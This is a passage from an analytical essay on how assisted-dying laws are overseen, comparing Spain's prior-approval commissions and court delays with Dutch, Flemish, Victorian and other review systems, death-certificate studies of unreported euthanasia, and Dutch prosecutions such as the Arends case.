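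Spain's results show that prior approval of each case can work at low volume, but no Spanish commission has had to work at anything like the Dutch volume. Assisted deaths were 0.13% of all deaths in Spain in 2025. Linde (2026), in *Las muertes por eutanasia crecieron un 32,6% en 2025*, describes this as far behind the pioneering countries. The ministry gives the Dutch share as 5.8%. At that share, Spain would have had around 25,000 assisted deaths instead of 574, and a doctor and a lawyer would have had to read each file within seven days.

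### A father goes to court

Prior approval also gives other people time to object. Noelia Castillo was a young woman in Catalonia who had become paraplegic after a suicide attempt. The Catalan commission approved her request in July 2024, and she was due to receive euthanasia on 2 August. Her father argued that mental illness had impaired her ability to decide. With the help of Abogados Cristianos (Christian Lawyers), a conservative campaign group, he persuaded a Barcelona court to suspend the procedure on 1 August.

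A judge in Barcelona ruled in Castillo's favour in March 2025, and Catalonia's high court did the same in September, but the suspension stayed in force while her father appealed. His further appeals also failed, and Castillo received euthanasia on 26 March 2026, nearly 20 months after the original date.

Francesc Augé, another Catalan, had his request approved, and his father also challenged it in court. The Spanish campaign group Derecho a Morir Dignamente (Right to Die with Dignity; DMD, 2025) called for changes to the law to prevent such cases. Augé attempted suicide in September 2026, after the courts had held up his euthanasia for more than two years, according to *Francesc Augé y la eutanasia que llega tarde* (Anido, 2026). By early November he was counting down to the procedure, according to an interview linked in Novo Castiñeiras's article.

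The law expressly allows patients to challenge a refusal in court but has no provision for challenging an approval. Relatives have relied instead on general administrative law, which lets anyone with a legitimate interest contest an official decision. In 2025 Catalonia's high court accepted that a father could have such an interest even though his child was an adult. Spain's constitutional court had already upheld the euthanasia law as a whole against a challenge by fifty deputies of the right-wing party Vox (Tribunal Constitucional, 2023).

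The son in *Mortier v. Belgium* went to court too late to affect his mother's case, but Castillo's father learned in time to stop the procedure. Judges examined her case while she could still speak for herself. If the commission had been wrong about her capacity, the courts could have saved her life. They concluded that the commission had been right, but by then she had spent 20 months in a condition it had already accepted as intolerable.

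A fire alarm that works before the decision takes effect therefore needs a rule on who may raise it and a deadline for dealing with it. Spain had deadlines for its doctors and commissions, but none that kept these court cases short. *Spain records 565 assisted dying cases in 2025 as euthanasia use rises* (Soto, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the health minister, Mónica García, was considering measures to reduce the delays. The lower house of parliament had agreed that month to consider a bill for the same purpose.

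### An official, a hospital committee and a registrar

Other places with prior approval require much less of the outside body. In the Australian state of Victoria, two doctors assess the patient, and one then applies to the state health department for a permit. An official reviews the doctors' forms and decides within three working days, without meeting the patient. The official can notice a missing assessment or a date that breaks the rules, but has little basis for disagreeing with two doctors about a prognosis.

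Stevie Martin, a lawyer at Cambridge, argues in *Judicial Pre-Approval and the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* that a lighter check can be much faster, comparing Victoria's median of 14 days from first to final request with an average of over two months in Spain. The Spanish figure is meant to include the commission's check, but the Victorian figure leaves out the official's, because the patient makes the final request before the doctor applies for the permit. In Spain, the median gap between the first and second requests was 16 days in 2024. Victoria is probably still faster overall, since its official has three working days and the Spanish pair has seven days, but the difference is smaller than Martin's comparison suggests.

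Martin also notes that 30% of Victoria's permit holders died without using the permit. The equivalent share in Spain was about 16% in both 2024 and 2025. Some became too ill too quickly. Others wanted the reassurance of having permission and never meant to use it, so a high share does not necessarily mean failure.

Victoria's parliament voted in November 2025 to loosen its assisted dying law. The main changes extended access to patients expected to live up to 12 months, whatever their illness, and cut the minimum time between first and final request from nine days to five.

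In Colombia a committee at the hospital or clinic decides. The national rules require it to include a lawyer and a psychiatrist or clinical psychologist as well as the doctor's peers. It has ten days to check that the patient meets the conditions and still wants to go ahead, and it can ask for further assessments. The committee brings more expertise to the substance of the case than Victoria's permit process does. But its members work alongside the doctors whose judgement they are checking, whereas a Spanish commission belongs to the regional administration. Conscientious objectors may not sit on the committee, which prevents members from blocking every request on principle but also excludes the people most inclined to ask hard questions.

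New Zealand's Registrar, an official in the Ministry of Health, checks only whether the procedure was followed. The two doctors decide whether the patient is terminally ill and competent, along with a psychiatrist if either doctor doubts the patient's competence.

The refusal rates of these bodies would be hard to compare even with complete figures. An official who finds a form missing can return the application, and the doctor can supply the form the next day, whereas a committee that finds the patient ineligible must refuse. The official may correct many applications and refuse hardly any, so a count of refusals understates how many problems a procedural check fixes and cannot be used to measure errors of substance.

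### From the High Court to a panel, and then to nothing

England and Wales came close to adopting prior approval, and Parliament considered two versions of it. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which the Labour MP Kim Leadbeater introduced in October 2024, would have let adults with less than six months to live ask for help to die. Once two doctors agreed, the patient would have had to apply to the High Court for approval. Martin points out that no country with legal assisted dying requires a court to approve each case. Leadbeater presented the extra layer as a strength.

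Experienced judges were among the critics. Sir James Munby, a former head of the court's Family Division, questioned what a judge should do. If the judge only confirmed that the doctors had signed the right forms, the hearing would add little. A judge who went further would be reconsidering medical opinions without medical training. Riley argued that High Court judges are used to settling end-of-life disputes between a hospital and a family, whereas most of these applications would have had no opposing party. The bill also left it to the patient to apply, while elsewhere the doctors guide the case through the approval process.

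A Commons committee replaced the court in the bill with a panel of a lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker, under an Assisted Dying Commissioner. Martin describes the panel as modelled on Spain's commissions. It would have been stricter in one respect, because it would normally have had to hear from the patient, while the pair reviewing a case in Spain may choose not to. The Commons passed the bill in June 2025.

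In the House of Lords, Lord Carlile proposed bringing the court back, with 40 designated family judges. Martin cites estimates of up to 6,000 applications a year, or up to 150 per judge. The family courts already had 4,000 children in cases that had been open for more than 100 weeks. Peers tabled over a thousand amendments to the bill, and it fell in spring 2026 when the parliamentary session ended before the Lords had finished with it, so neither the court nor the panel ever heard a case.

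### Does the extra check make anyone safer?

Mullock and Lewis (2025), two lawyers and ethicists at the University of Manchester, make the academic case for prior approval in *Assisted dying, vulnerability and the potential value of prospective legal authorisation*. They start from the view that the present ban in England and Wales protects vulnerable people but ignores their autonomy. They argue that legal authorisation in advance could better protect vulnerable people and also strengthen their control over the end of their lives, although it risks being a burden for applicants.

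The claim about autonomy has some support. A patient who asks to die because a relative is pressing them, or because nobody has offered decent palliative care, is not making a free choice, and an outsider who finds this out in time can intervene. Appeals in Spain also support the claim. A patient whose doctor wrongly refuses can appeal to a commission, and in 2025 the commissions upheld 20 appeals. The commissions' pairs refused 13 requests that year, according to provisional figures from DMD (2026). If the final number is similar, the commissions overturned more refusals by doctors than they issued themselves, though a few of the 20 appeals may have been against their own pairs.

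Mullock and Lewis make their claim "in principle", while Riley objects on practical grounds. Riley accepts that having more people check a case should mean fewer mistakes, but doubts that this justifies the delay and the burden. Riley adds that even a judge who approved everything could take up more working hours than the courts have. Martin makes a similar argument about Victoria's light check, where no data indicate a greater risk to vulnerable people.

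Neither side has enough evidence about whether prior approval reduces wrongful deaths. Martin measures risk by how often a review body finds that doctors helped an ineligible person to die, a measure with the same weakness as the low Dutch rate of adverse findings. Supporters of prior approval cannot point to a measured drop in wrongful deaths. Refusals alone do not show a drop, because a refusal prevents a wrongful death only if the patient was ineligible.

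The Spanish figures weaken one part of Riley's objection. Most of the waiting in Spain comes from the two doctors and the compulsory gap between requests, and a country could shorten both without giving up the outside check. But the figures strengthen another part. Ten days is a long time to wait for that check when someone has only weeks to live, and 45 people died during that wait in one year. On this evidence, prior approval is easier to defend for patients who are not close to death, such as those with psychiatric or chronic conditions, because they have time to wait and their eligibility is usually harder to judge. For a patient in the last weeks of cancer, a check within a day or two, or one afterwards, may do less harm.

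### Reading a low refusal rate

Spain's commissions refused 4% of the cases that reached them in 2024, and probably about 2% in 2025, if DMD's count of 13 refusals is close to the final number. The Dutch committees object to one case in a thousand, so the Spanish rate for 2024 was almost forty times as high. This gap doesn't measure the relative quality of the two checks, because people are readier to say no when the consequences are less serious. A Dutch committee that objects has found that a doctor broke the law and must refer the case to prosecutors, whereas a Spanish pair that refuses only stops the case from going ahead, and the patient can appeal. Spanish doctors also have far less experience of euthanasia than Dutch ones, so they may send in more weak cases.

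Good preparation explains at least part of the low rate. Two doctors can refuse a case before it reaches the commission, and in 2024 they did so 136 times. The refusal rate falls at each stage, as we would expect if each one removes some of the doubtful cases. Across all stages, refusals ended 5% of cancer cases in 2024 but 46% of cases where the patient had several illnesses at once, and it is much harder to say whether such a combination counts as serious and incurable. These figures don't separate the doctors' refusals from the commission's, so the doctors may have done nearly all of the sorting.

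Deterrence would look much the same. A doctor who expects the commission to reject a weak case may talk the patient out of applying or never start the paperwork, which is a benefit if the patient was ineligible. But a doctor who dreads the procedure may turn away eligible patients in the same way. Neither kind of case would appear among the commission's refusals. Both kinds of deterrence could have contributed to the very low number of requests in the Valencian Community.

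The explanation least favorable to the pairs is that they approve almost everything routinely. Anyone who sees hundreds of sound cases for each bad one runs this risk, including people who approve an AI system's output. Refusals at all stages fell from 24.5% of cases in 2023 to 15.2% in 2024 and 13.5% in 2025, while the number of cases grew by more than half. This trend is consistent with routine approval, but doctors learning the rules would have produced the same trend.

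Appeals give Spain a rough measure of how often its doctors and commissions wrongly refuse a request, but it has almost no measure of how often they wrongly approve one, which is the error that prior approval exists to prevent. When a patient appeals, people who had no part in the refusal review the case, and they have reversed more than a quarter of the refusals they reviewed. That is a high rate, even allowing for the fact that patients mostly appeal when they have a good case. Nobody routinely reviews approvals in the same way. The commission that approved a case checks it again later, but mainly for procedure, and few relatives go to court.

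A blind second reading of sample files, as suggested for the Dutch committees, would help measure it. In Spain, a pair from another region could do this second reading before anyone acted on the first pair's answer. The commissions could also publish how often the doctor and the lawyer in a pair disagree. These numbers should already exist, because the law sends every such disagreement to the full commission. If a doctor and a lawyer who are supposed to judge independently never disagreed in hundreds of difficult cases, one of them would probably not be checking the files.

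## Finding out how many cases are never reported

Rereading files exposes mistakes only in submitted cases. A Dutch committee never sees a euthanasia that the doctor did not report, and a Spanish commission never sees one for which nobody asked permission. To count these cases, researchers need a source other than doctors' reports. In the Netherlands and Belgium, they have used death certificates, because every death has one.

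### Starting from the deaths

Dutch researchers first ran their death certificate study in 1990 and have repeated it six times. *Vierde evaluatie Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding* reports the results for 2021. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, samples certificates from August to November and sends each certifying doctor a questionnaire about the patient's death. If that doctor did not treat the patient, the office asks who did.

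For 2021 it sorted the deaths into 11 groups, largely by how likely it was that a medical decision had hastened them. It sampled half of the deaths where the certificate pointed to euthanasia or assisted suicide, but only about 7% of those where a medical decision was unlikely. This gives the researchers more cases of euthanasia to study. They correct for the uneven sampling by giving more weight to answers from the groups they sampled less.

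The two most important questions avoid the word "euthanasia", which doctors may misunderstand. In one, the researchers ask whether the patient died from a drug that a doctor had prescribed, supplied or given with the explicit purpose of hastening death or of enabling the patient to end their own life. In the other, they ask whether the patient had explicitly requested this. If the doctor answers yes to both, the researchers count the death as euthanasia if someone else gave the drug, and as assisted suicide if the patient took it. Dierickx (2018), in *Euthanasia practice in Belgium*, traces this classification to the Dutch study of 1990. The researchers also ask which term the doctor would use for the act, and whether the doctor reported it.

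Doctors have to trust that nobody will trace their answers, because admitting to an unreported euthanasia means admitting to a possible crime. In the Belgian version of the study, a lawyer acted as go-between for the doctors, the researchers and the agency that holds the certificates.

### The calculation for 2021

The reporting rate is the number of cases that doctors reported divided by the estimated number of all cases. For 2021 the researchers estimated about 9,025 cases of euthanasia and 250 of assisted suicide, and the committees received 7,666 reports:

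7,666 ÷ 9,275 = 0.83, or 83%

About 1,600 cases therefore went unreported. Statistics Netherlands' *Deaths by medical end-of-life decision; age, cause of death* gives slightly different estimates (9,038 and 245), but they lead to the same percentage.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 94%. The committees know exactly how many reports they received, so the uncertainty comes from the estimated total number of cases. At 94%, doctors left about 500 cases unreported, and at 72%, about 3,000.

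The interval is wide because the estimate rests on only 353 cases and some answers count for far more than others. If doctors in every group responded at the average rate, one answer about a death in the "unlikely" group represented roughly 150 deaths in the annual figure, while one about a death whose certificate mentioned euthanasia represented roughly 20. A few unexpected answers can therefore move the total by hundreds.

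Doctors returned 29% of the questionnaires, compared with 78% in 2015. Stricter privacy rules had made it harder to reach the treating doctor, the questionnaire was digital for the first time, and the survey took place during the pandemic. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex, cause of death, marital status and province, but could not adjust for a doctor's reluctance to answer. If doctors who had not reported cases were less likely to respond, the true reporting rate is lower than 83%.

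As a rough check, 87% of the doctors said they had reported the act when the researchers classified it as euthanasia or assisted suicide. The two figures agree fairly well, though a biased sample would distort both.

### From 18% to 83%

The table gives the results of all seven rounds. The last column is the difference between the estimated number of cases and the number of reports, rounded to the nearest hundred.

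| Year | Estimated cases | Reports | Reporting rate (95% interval) | Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2,700 | 486 | 18% (16–23%) | 2,200 |
| 1995 | 3,600 | 1,466 | 41% (35–49%) | 2,100 |
| 2001 | 3,800 | 2,054 | 54% (50–67%) | 1,700 |
| 2005 | 2,425 | 1,933 | 80% (72–90%) | 500 |
| 2010 | 4,050 | 3,136 | 77% (72–92%) | 900 |
| 2015 | 6,800 | 5,516 | 81% (74–91%) | 1,300 |
| 2021 | 9,275 | 7,666 | 83% (72–94%) | 1,600 |

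The Dutch euthanasia law, which put criteria developed by the courts into statute, took effect in 2002. The reporting rate then rose from 54% to 80%, but the rise alone doesn't show that the law's protection for doctors who report led them to disclose cases they would previously have hidden.

The underlying numbers don't support that. Doctors reported slightly fewer cases in 2005 than in 2001, but the reporting rate rose because the estimated total number of cases fell by more than a third. If the total had stayed at 3,800, the 2005 rate would have been 51%.

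Doctors may really have performed euthanasia less often in 2005. They may also have turned to other ways of easing a death, or started to describe the same acts differently. Between 2001 and 2005, the share of deaths in which the main medical decision was to increase pain or symptom relief, knowing that this might hasten death, rose from 21% to 25%. If some acts moved from the euthanasia category to this one, the reporting rate improved without any more deaths coming under review. The clearer gain came before the law, when reports quadrupled between 1990 and 2001.

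Since 2005 the reporting rate has hardly changed, and the intervals for all four rounds overlap. But the number of cases has nearly quadrupled, so the number of unreported cases has tripled even though the rate stayed at about 80%. If the rate was still 83% in 2025, when the committees received 10,341 reports, about 2,100 cases went unreported that year.

### Doctors who do not call it euthanasia

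The answers for 2021 suggest that cases go unreported for some reason other than doctors hiding the ones in which they broke the rules. This table shows how often doctors reported acts that the researchers had classified as euthanasia or assisted suicide. The percentages are weighted, so they do not correspond to whole numbers of cases.

| The act | Cases in the sample | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor called it euthanasia or assisted suicide | 276 | 100% |
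| Doctor called it symptom control or sedation | 23 | 4% |
| Muscle relaxant or barbiturate | 269 | 99% |
| Morphine, without either of those | 19 | 9% or 19% |
| Benzodiazepine only | 3 | 0% |
| Life shortened by more than four weeks | 123 | 100% |
| Life shortened by one to four weeks | 107 | 96% |
| Life shortened by less than a week | 70 | 57% |

The evaluation gives both figures for morphine, one in its text and the other in a table. Either way, doctors rarely reported these cases.

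Doctors said they had not reported 22 of the acts. In 20 of these cases, the doctor thought they had not ended a life. One doctor said the case had not met the due care criteria, and one gave no reason. Admitted concealment seems rare, but a doctor determined to conceal a case might not have returned the questionnaire.

The choice of drugs helps to explain the confusion. A doctor who gives the standard combination of a barbiturate, to induce a coma, and a muscle relaxant can hardly mistake it for pain relief, and every doctor in the sample who had used a muscle relaxant chose the term "euthanasia". Morphine and benzodiazepines (a type of sedative) are ordinary treatments for dying patients, so whether a doctor who gives them is relieving symptoms or ending a life may depend only on what the doctor intends. Doctors who had used these drugs chose "euthanasia" as the best term in just 3% of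 cases.

Such treatment is also very common. Statistics Netherlands' *End-of-life care often involves pain or symptom management* reports that in 30% of Dutch deaths in 2021, doctors gave pain or symptom relief, taking into account that it might shorten the patient's life. Palliative sedation, which keeps a patient deeply unconscious until death, preceded 23% of deaths, up from 8% in 2005. The Dutch guideline allows it only for patients expected to die within two weeks, and the Dutch medical association holds that it does not shorten life when done properly. Almost 39,000 deaths a year follow palliative sedation, so doctors would need to mislabel only a small share of them to account for most of the unreported euthanasia.

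The researchers' label may not always be right. Suppose a doctor gives an ordinary dose of morphine to a patient who has hours to live and has asked to die, and later says the purpose was to hasten death. The morphine may not have affected when the patient died, and if so, calling this an unreported euthanasia would overstate the problem. But if the doctor meant to end the patient's life and the drug did so, the law applies whatever the doctor calls it.

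The reporting rate depends heavily on which acts count as euthanasia or assisted suicide. About 12% of the acts that the researchers classified this way involved none of the usual drugs. Without those acts, the estimated total falls to about 8,160 and the reporting rate rises to about 94%. Statistics Netherlands counts a further 2,657 deaths in which doctors increased symptom relief partly to hasten death. If a quarter of these were also counted as euthanasia, the rate would fall to 77%.

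Courts face the same difficulty. Dutch prosecutors charged a doctor with killing his mother-in-law, a nursing home resident, by giving her sedatives in 2016. He said this was palliative sedation under the guideline at the time, and in 2022 the court in Limburg agreed and acquitted him.

Van der Heide and colleagues think this uncertainty is the main reason the reporting rate has stayed near 80%. They recommended clarifying which acts the law covers, either in the law itself or through training, but did not expect the confusion to disappear completely. It seems to have eased somewhat, as doctors agreed with the researchers' label in 76% of cases in 2005 and 86% in 2021.

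More reminders to report would probably do little, since Dutch doctors already report almost everything they recognise as euthanasia. The weakness is that doctors themselves decide whether they have done anything that needs review, and the same may be true of companies that report their own AI incidents.

### Half of the cases in Flanders

In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, doctors reported far fewer cases. Smets, Bilsen and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting of euthanasia in medical practice in Flanders, Belgium*, studied deaths from June to November 2007, five years after Belgium legalised euthanasia. They sampled 6,927 death certificates and removed 725 for which no doctor could have answered. Doctors returned questionnaires for 3,623 of the remaining 6,202 deaths (58.4%).

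The researchers found 137 cases of euthanasia in the sample, from which they estimated 1,040 for the whole year. They used the doctors' own answers to estimate that 549 of these were reported, because official figures did not reliably separate Flanders from the rest of Belgium. That is a reporting rate of 52.8%, with a 95% interval from 43.9% to 60.5%. The true rate could be lower, since some doctors may have said they reported a case when they had not.

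In Flanders too, whether doctors reported a case depended on what they called it. They reported 93.1% of the cases they themselves called euthanasia and 7.8% of the others. In 76.7% of the unreported cases, doctors said they had not reported the act because they had not seen it as euthanasia. Other reasons were the paperwork (17.9%), the possibility that they had not met all the legal requirements (11.9%), the view that euthanasia is a private matter between doctor and patient (about 9%) and possible legal consequences (2.3%). Doctors could give more than one reason. Some therefore knowingly left euthanasia unreported, but this accounted for fewer cases than not seeing the act as euthanasia.

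Smets and colleagues also compared how doctors had handled the two groups of cases.

| Flanders, 2007 | Reported cases | Unreported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patient made only a verbal request | 17.6% | 87.7% |
| Doctor consulted another physician | 97.5% | 54.6% |
| Doctor consulted a palliative care specialist | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| Opioids or sedatives ended the patient's life | 4.4% | 92.1% |
| A nurse alone gave the drugs | 0% | 41.3% |

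Belgian law requires a written request and a second physician's opinion, and only a physician may perform euthanasia. Unreported cases met these requirements much less often than reported ones. But a doctor who believes they are treating pain has no reason to ask for a written request to die, and may well leave the injection to a nurse. Mislabelling euthanasia as pain treatment could have caused both the missing safeguards and the missing report, so the table doesn't show that careless doctors hid their cases.

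If the treating doctor doesn't recognise an act as assisted dying, neither the second doctor's opinion nor the commission's review happens reliably. Two safeguards that look independent can therefore both fail because of one mistake.

It may not be useful to count some of these acts as euthanasia. In about half of the unreported cases where doctors had used opioids to hasten death, the doctors said the dose was no higher than the patient's symptoms required. The study cannot show which of those patients would have died at the same time anyway.

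The 52.8% reporting rate is from Flanders in 2007 and should not be taken as current. Researchers surveyed Flemish deaths again in 2013, and Dierickx used the results to study how practice had changed. The rate also cannot be applied to French-speaking Belgium, where end-of-life practice differs. Counts of reported cases cannot replace surveys of deaths. In *Incidence and Prevalence of Reported Euthanasia Cases in Belgium, 2002 to 2023*, Wels and Hamarat (2025) analysed all 33,580 valid reported cases and concluded that the Belgian safeguards appear effective. That conclusion can only apply to reported cases, which were about half of the total in Flanders in 2007.

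Canada's reporting rate is unknown because federal monitoring relies on reported cases. Working it out would require an independent survey of deaths, like the Dutch one.

### What the committees did not see

In 2021 the Dutch committees reached seven adverse findings. That count excludes any breaches in the roughly 1,600 cases that nobody reported. If doctors had broken one of the due care criteria in one in ten of those cases, there would have been about 160 breaches, more than 20 times as many as the committees found.

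The one-in-ten figure may be far too low. Dutch doctors usually get the required second opinion from SCEN, a national consultation service. None of the unreported cases in the 2021 sample had gone through SCEN. A few of the doctors involved may have asked a colleague informally, but most unreported cases probably lacked a proper independent consultation. The committees faulted the consultation just 15 times from 2017 to 2022, in part because they review only reported cases, where this failure was least likely.

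Reported files also make the methods doctors use to end lives look more uniform than they are. Buiting, van Delden and colleagues (2009), in *Reporting of euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in the Netherlands*, studied 158 approved files from 2005, nearly half of which the committees had queried. In 76% the doctor had used a barbiturate followed by a muscle relaxant, and in 19% a barbiturate alone. The rest mentioned only a muscle relaxant or did not name the drug. These files suggest that Dutch doctors never use morphine for euthanasia, but the death certificate study for the same year found morphine, without the usual drugs, in 18% of cases.

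In roughly nine in ten of the unreported cases in the 2021 sample, doctors thought they had shortened the patient's life by less than a week. They reported every case in which they thought they had shortened it by more than four weeks. This is partly reassuring, because the committees therefore see nearly all the cases where a mistaken decision would shorten the patient's life by months or years. But these are the doctors' own estimates, and a patient with a few days left can still be put under pressure or misunderstood.

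Statistics Netherlands estimates that in 2021 doctors ended the lives of 517 patients who had not explicitly asked for it. These deaths don't count as euthanasia, so even a reporting rate of 100% would not include them. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only nine cases. The doctor called the act palliative sedation in six of these cases and symptom control in two. All nine patients received morphine, and several had dementia or were in a coma. An outside reviewer might have more questions about these deaths than about an ordinary euthanasia, but the doctors gave no sign that they thought there was anything to report.

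### Would prior approval catch these cases?

Prior approval would not solve the main problem. A doctor who believes they are easing a patient's symptoms will not apply for permission to end the patient's life, just as a Dutch doctor who believes this does not report the case. Prior approval could have made a difference in at most two of the 22 unreported Dutch cases, because in the other 20 the doctor did not think they had ended a life. Controlling the supply of the usual euthanasia drugs would not help much either, since hospitals and family doctors need morphine and sedatives every day.

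A legal ban on acting without permission also doesn't guarantee that doctors will ask for permission. Dierickx notes that a study done before Belgium legalised euthanasia found Flemish doctors already practising it.

Where doctors do apply, prior approval makes missing reports easier to detect. A Spanish commission knows which cases it has approved, so it can notice when no report arrives after the death, whereas a Dutch committee doesn't know which reports to expect. This would matter more in a place like Flanders in 2007, where some doctors knew they had performed euthanasia but didn't report it, than in the Netherlands, where that seems to be very rare.

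Prior approval could even increase the number of unrecognised cases. Most unreported Dutch cases involved patients in their last week of life, and a Spanish patient that close to death has almost no chance of completing the approval procedure in time. The doctor may offer deep sedation instead. That is often good care, but some doctors may use it to hasten death covertly because the procedure is too slow. This is a guess about how doctors respond to delay, and Spain's official figures cannot be used to test it, because they cover only patients who made a formal request.

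A death certificate study could test whether cases go unreported in Spain, but it would have to be large. Assisted deaths are so rare there that a simple random sample of 10,000 deaths would contain about 13. As in the Netherlands, researchers would need to take more of their sample from the deaths where a medical decision was most likely.

Review bodies could also look for unrecognised cases themselves, whichever design their country uses. They could sample deaths where the records show deep sedation or a steep rise in morphine shortly before the end, and ask an independent doctor to read the notes. In the Netherlands in 2021, among patients who received morphine and whose main end-of-life decision was stronger symptom relief, doctors sharply raised the dose or started the drug on the last day in 8% to 16% of cases, depending on the doctor's specialty. Most of those doses were probably justified,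 but the sample would still include cases that doctors had mislabelled, because review bodies would select deaths by the treatment recorded, not by the doctor's label.

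## What to do when a case breaks the rules

Finding more cases helps only if the response to those that broke the rules changes what doctors do. The Netherlands and Belgium send such cases to criminal prosecutors, who have hardly ever taken a doctor to court.

### What followed 44 adverse findings

A Dutch committee must by law send every adverse finding to the Public Prosecution Service and to the health inspectorate, which supervises the quality of care. Those two bodies decide separately what to do, and the committee itself cannot fine, suspend or reprimand the doctor. *Vierde evaluatie Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding* gives the outcomes for the 44 adverse findings from 2017 to 2022, except for some 2022 cases that were still open.

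The inspectorate invites the doctor to discuss what happened. It wants to know whether the doctor acted with integrity, has learned from the case and is open to review. The process usually takes three to eight months. Of the cases it had finished, the inspectorate closed all but one without further action.

The exception was a 2017 case of euthanasia for a patient with advanced dementia. The independent consultant visited the patient, watched video footage and saw no unbearable suffering. The doctor went ahead because a colleague at an organisation specialising in euthanasia disagreed with the consultant. The committee said this colleague was not independent and had hardly explained her opinion. The inspectorate filed a disciplinary complaint, partly to get a ruling on where the limits lay. In August 2020 the tribunal gave the doctor a warning.

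Prosecutors can dismiss a case, dismiss it on conditions, open a criminal investigation or take the doctor to court. Their guideline treats two of the six due care criteria, the voluntary request and the unbearable suffering, as the core of the law. A breach of either should in principle lead to prosecution, while other breaches usually end in dismissal. Many of the findings concerned a core criterion, but prosecutors took no doctor to court in the cases they had decided. They dismissed nine cases on conditions and the rest outright.

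Prosecutors dismissed nine cases conditionally, usually on the condition that the doctor not commit a similar offence for a year. If the doctor did, they could also revive the old case. For one doctor, the condition lasted three years and included a ban on any involvement in euthanasia. Seven of the nine cases concerned the consultation or the medical care, which the guideline ranks as less serious. In the medical cases, prosecutors thought the doctor had taken too great a risk of complications and pain. Bad technique can hurt a patient directly, whereas many of the findings about the request or the suffering were based on the lack of a psychiatrist's opinion.

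In another case, a physician assistant gave the lethal drugs, which only a doctor may do. The family doctor had handed them to him in an emergency. Her form said she had given the drugs herself, because she had filled it in beforehand and forgotten to correct it. The committee discovered the error because the form also mentioned the ambulance service and she answered its questions honestly. Prosecutors found too little evidence that she had meant to mislead anyone. They dismissed the case against her with conditions, and the case against the assistant without conditions because he had not known the rule.

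Even without a trial, the process can be hard on a doctor. Cases about a core criterion usually took prosecutors more than a year and sometimes more than two. One doctor who performed euthanasia in 2017 waited until late 2020 for a conditional dismissal. Prosecutors acknowledged the strain but argued that an investigation also serves the doctor's interests, because prosecutors have the power to establish the facts more precisely than a committee can.

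From 2002 to 2022 the committees reviewed 91,565 reports and made 133 adverse findings, according to a government letter published in Tweede Kamer's *Evaluatie van de Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding* (2024). One of those findings led to a prosecution.

### The Arends case

The patient, a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease, died in a nursing home in The Hague in April 2016. While she could still decide for herself, she had written that she wanted euthanasia and did not want to live in a home for people with dementia. A later version of this statement said she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. By 2016 she no longer understood what euthanasia was. She sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too early.

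Her doctor, Marinou Arends, relied on the written request after talking to the family, and two independent doctors agreed that the case met the criteria. Arends put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. When Arends injected the drug that induces a coma, the woman started to get up, and relatives held her while Arends gave the rest. The review committee found that Arends had failed to meet the criteria for a voluntary request and for medical care.

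A disciplinary tribunal reprimanded Arends in July 2018, and in March 2019 the appeal tribunal reduced this to a warning, the lightest sanction it had. Prosecutors meanwhile charged her and asked the criminal court to find her guilty but impose no punishment. In September 2019 the court ruled that she had met the due care criteria and did not have to check the request with a patient who could no longer understand the question.

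Prosecutors did not appeal, partly out of restraint. Instead, the procurator general at the Supreme Court asked it to review both judgments "in the interest of the law", a procedure that settles a legal question without changing the result for the people involved. In April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the criminal judgment and quashed the disciplinary one. It held that a disciplinary tribunal must judge the doctor's conduct independently and not rely too heavily on the review committee's opinion. Because of the procedure, however, Arends kept her warning. Some legal scholars were surprised that the appeal tribunal did not correct its own decision, though the law is unclear on whether it could.

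The Supreme Court also told criminal judges to be cautious about deciding what medical conduct is acceptable, and wrote that prosecution is not always the most appropriate response. Prosecutors have since cited this passage when dismissing cases.

Lawyers disagreed about the order of the proceedings. Some thought a criminal trial was unnecessary once a tribunal had dealt with the doctor. Others thought the inspectorate should have waited, because the committee's finding concerned one of the core criteria. Dutch law allows both proceedings because they address different questions, but nobody seems to have coordinated them.

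Many commentators still thought the prosecution worthwhile in hindsight, because it produced an authoritative ruling on written requests, which the law covers in a single vague clause. The trial served mainly to clarify the law, though one doctor had to be prosecuted for that to happen. This purpose also helps explain why prosecutors asked for a conviction without punishment.

The previous official evaluation, in 2017, suggested looking into whether the Supreme Court could review a committee's verdict directly, "in the interest of the law". The chair of the committees supported the idea because the court could then answer legal questions without a doctor being put on trial. The justice minister rejected it in 2021, on the advice of the prosecution service and the procurator general. The Supreme Court can therefore interpret the euthanasia law in a criminal case only after prosecutors have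 charged someone.

### Did the prosecution make doctors more cautious?

Reports of euthanasia and assisted suicide fell by 7% in 2018, after years of growth. A common explanation is that the criminal investigations frightened doctors. If so, reports should have fallen most for the kinds of case where doctors had most to fear. The table uses figures from the Dutch evaluation. "Complex cases" are those involving a psychiatric disorder, dementia or an accumulation of old-age conditions.

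| Year | All reports | Complex cases | Other cases | Adverse findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6,585 | 545 | 6,040 | 12 |
| 2018 | 6,126 | 418 | 5,708 | 6 |
| 2019 | 6,361 | 402 | 5,959 | 4 |
| 2020 | 6,938 | 493 | 6,445 | 2 |
| 2021 | 7,666 | 637 | 7,029 | 7 |
| 2022 | 8,720 | 781 | 7,939 | 13 |

Complex cases fell by 23% in 2018, compared with 5.5% for other cases. They also recovered faster after the courts cleared Arends, growing by 58% between 2019 and 2021 while other cases grew by 18%. We would expect both patterns if doctors had become wary of difficult requests and then relaxed.

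Other evidence weakens the case that fear of prosecution caused the fall in reports. Of the 459 reports that "disappeared" in 2018, 332 were not complex cases. Most patients in that group had cancer, and a doctor who helps a dying cancer patient has little reason to expect a prosecution. The charge against Arends also came too late to have caused the fall, though the investigation could have. Prosecutors announced the investigation in September 2017 but did not announce the charge until November 2018, when the year was nearly over. Reports rose again in 2019, the year of the trial.

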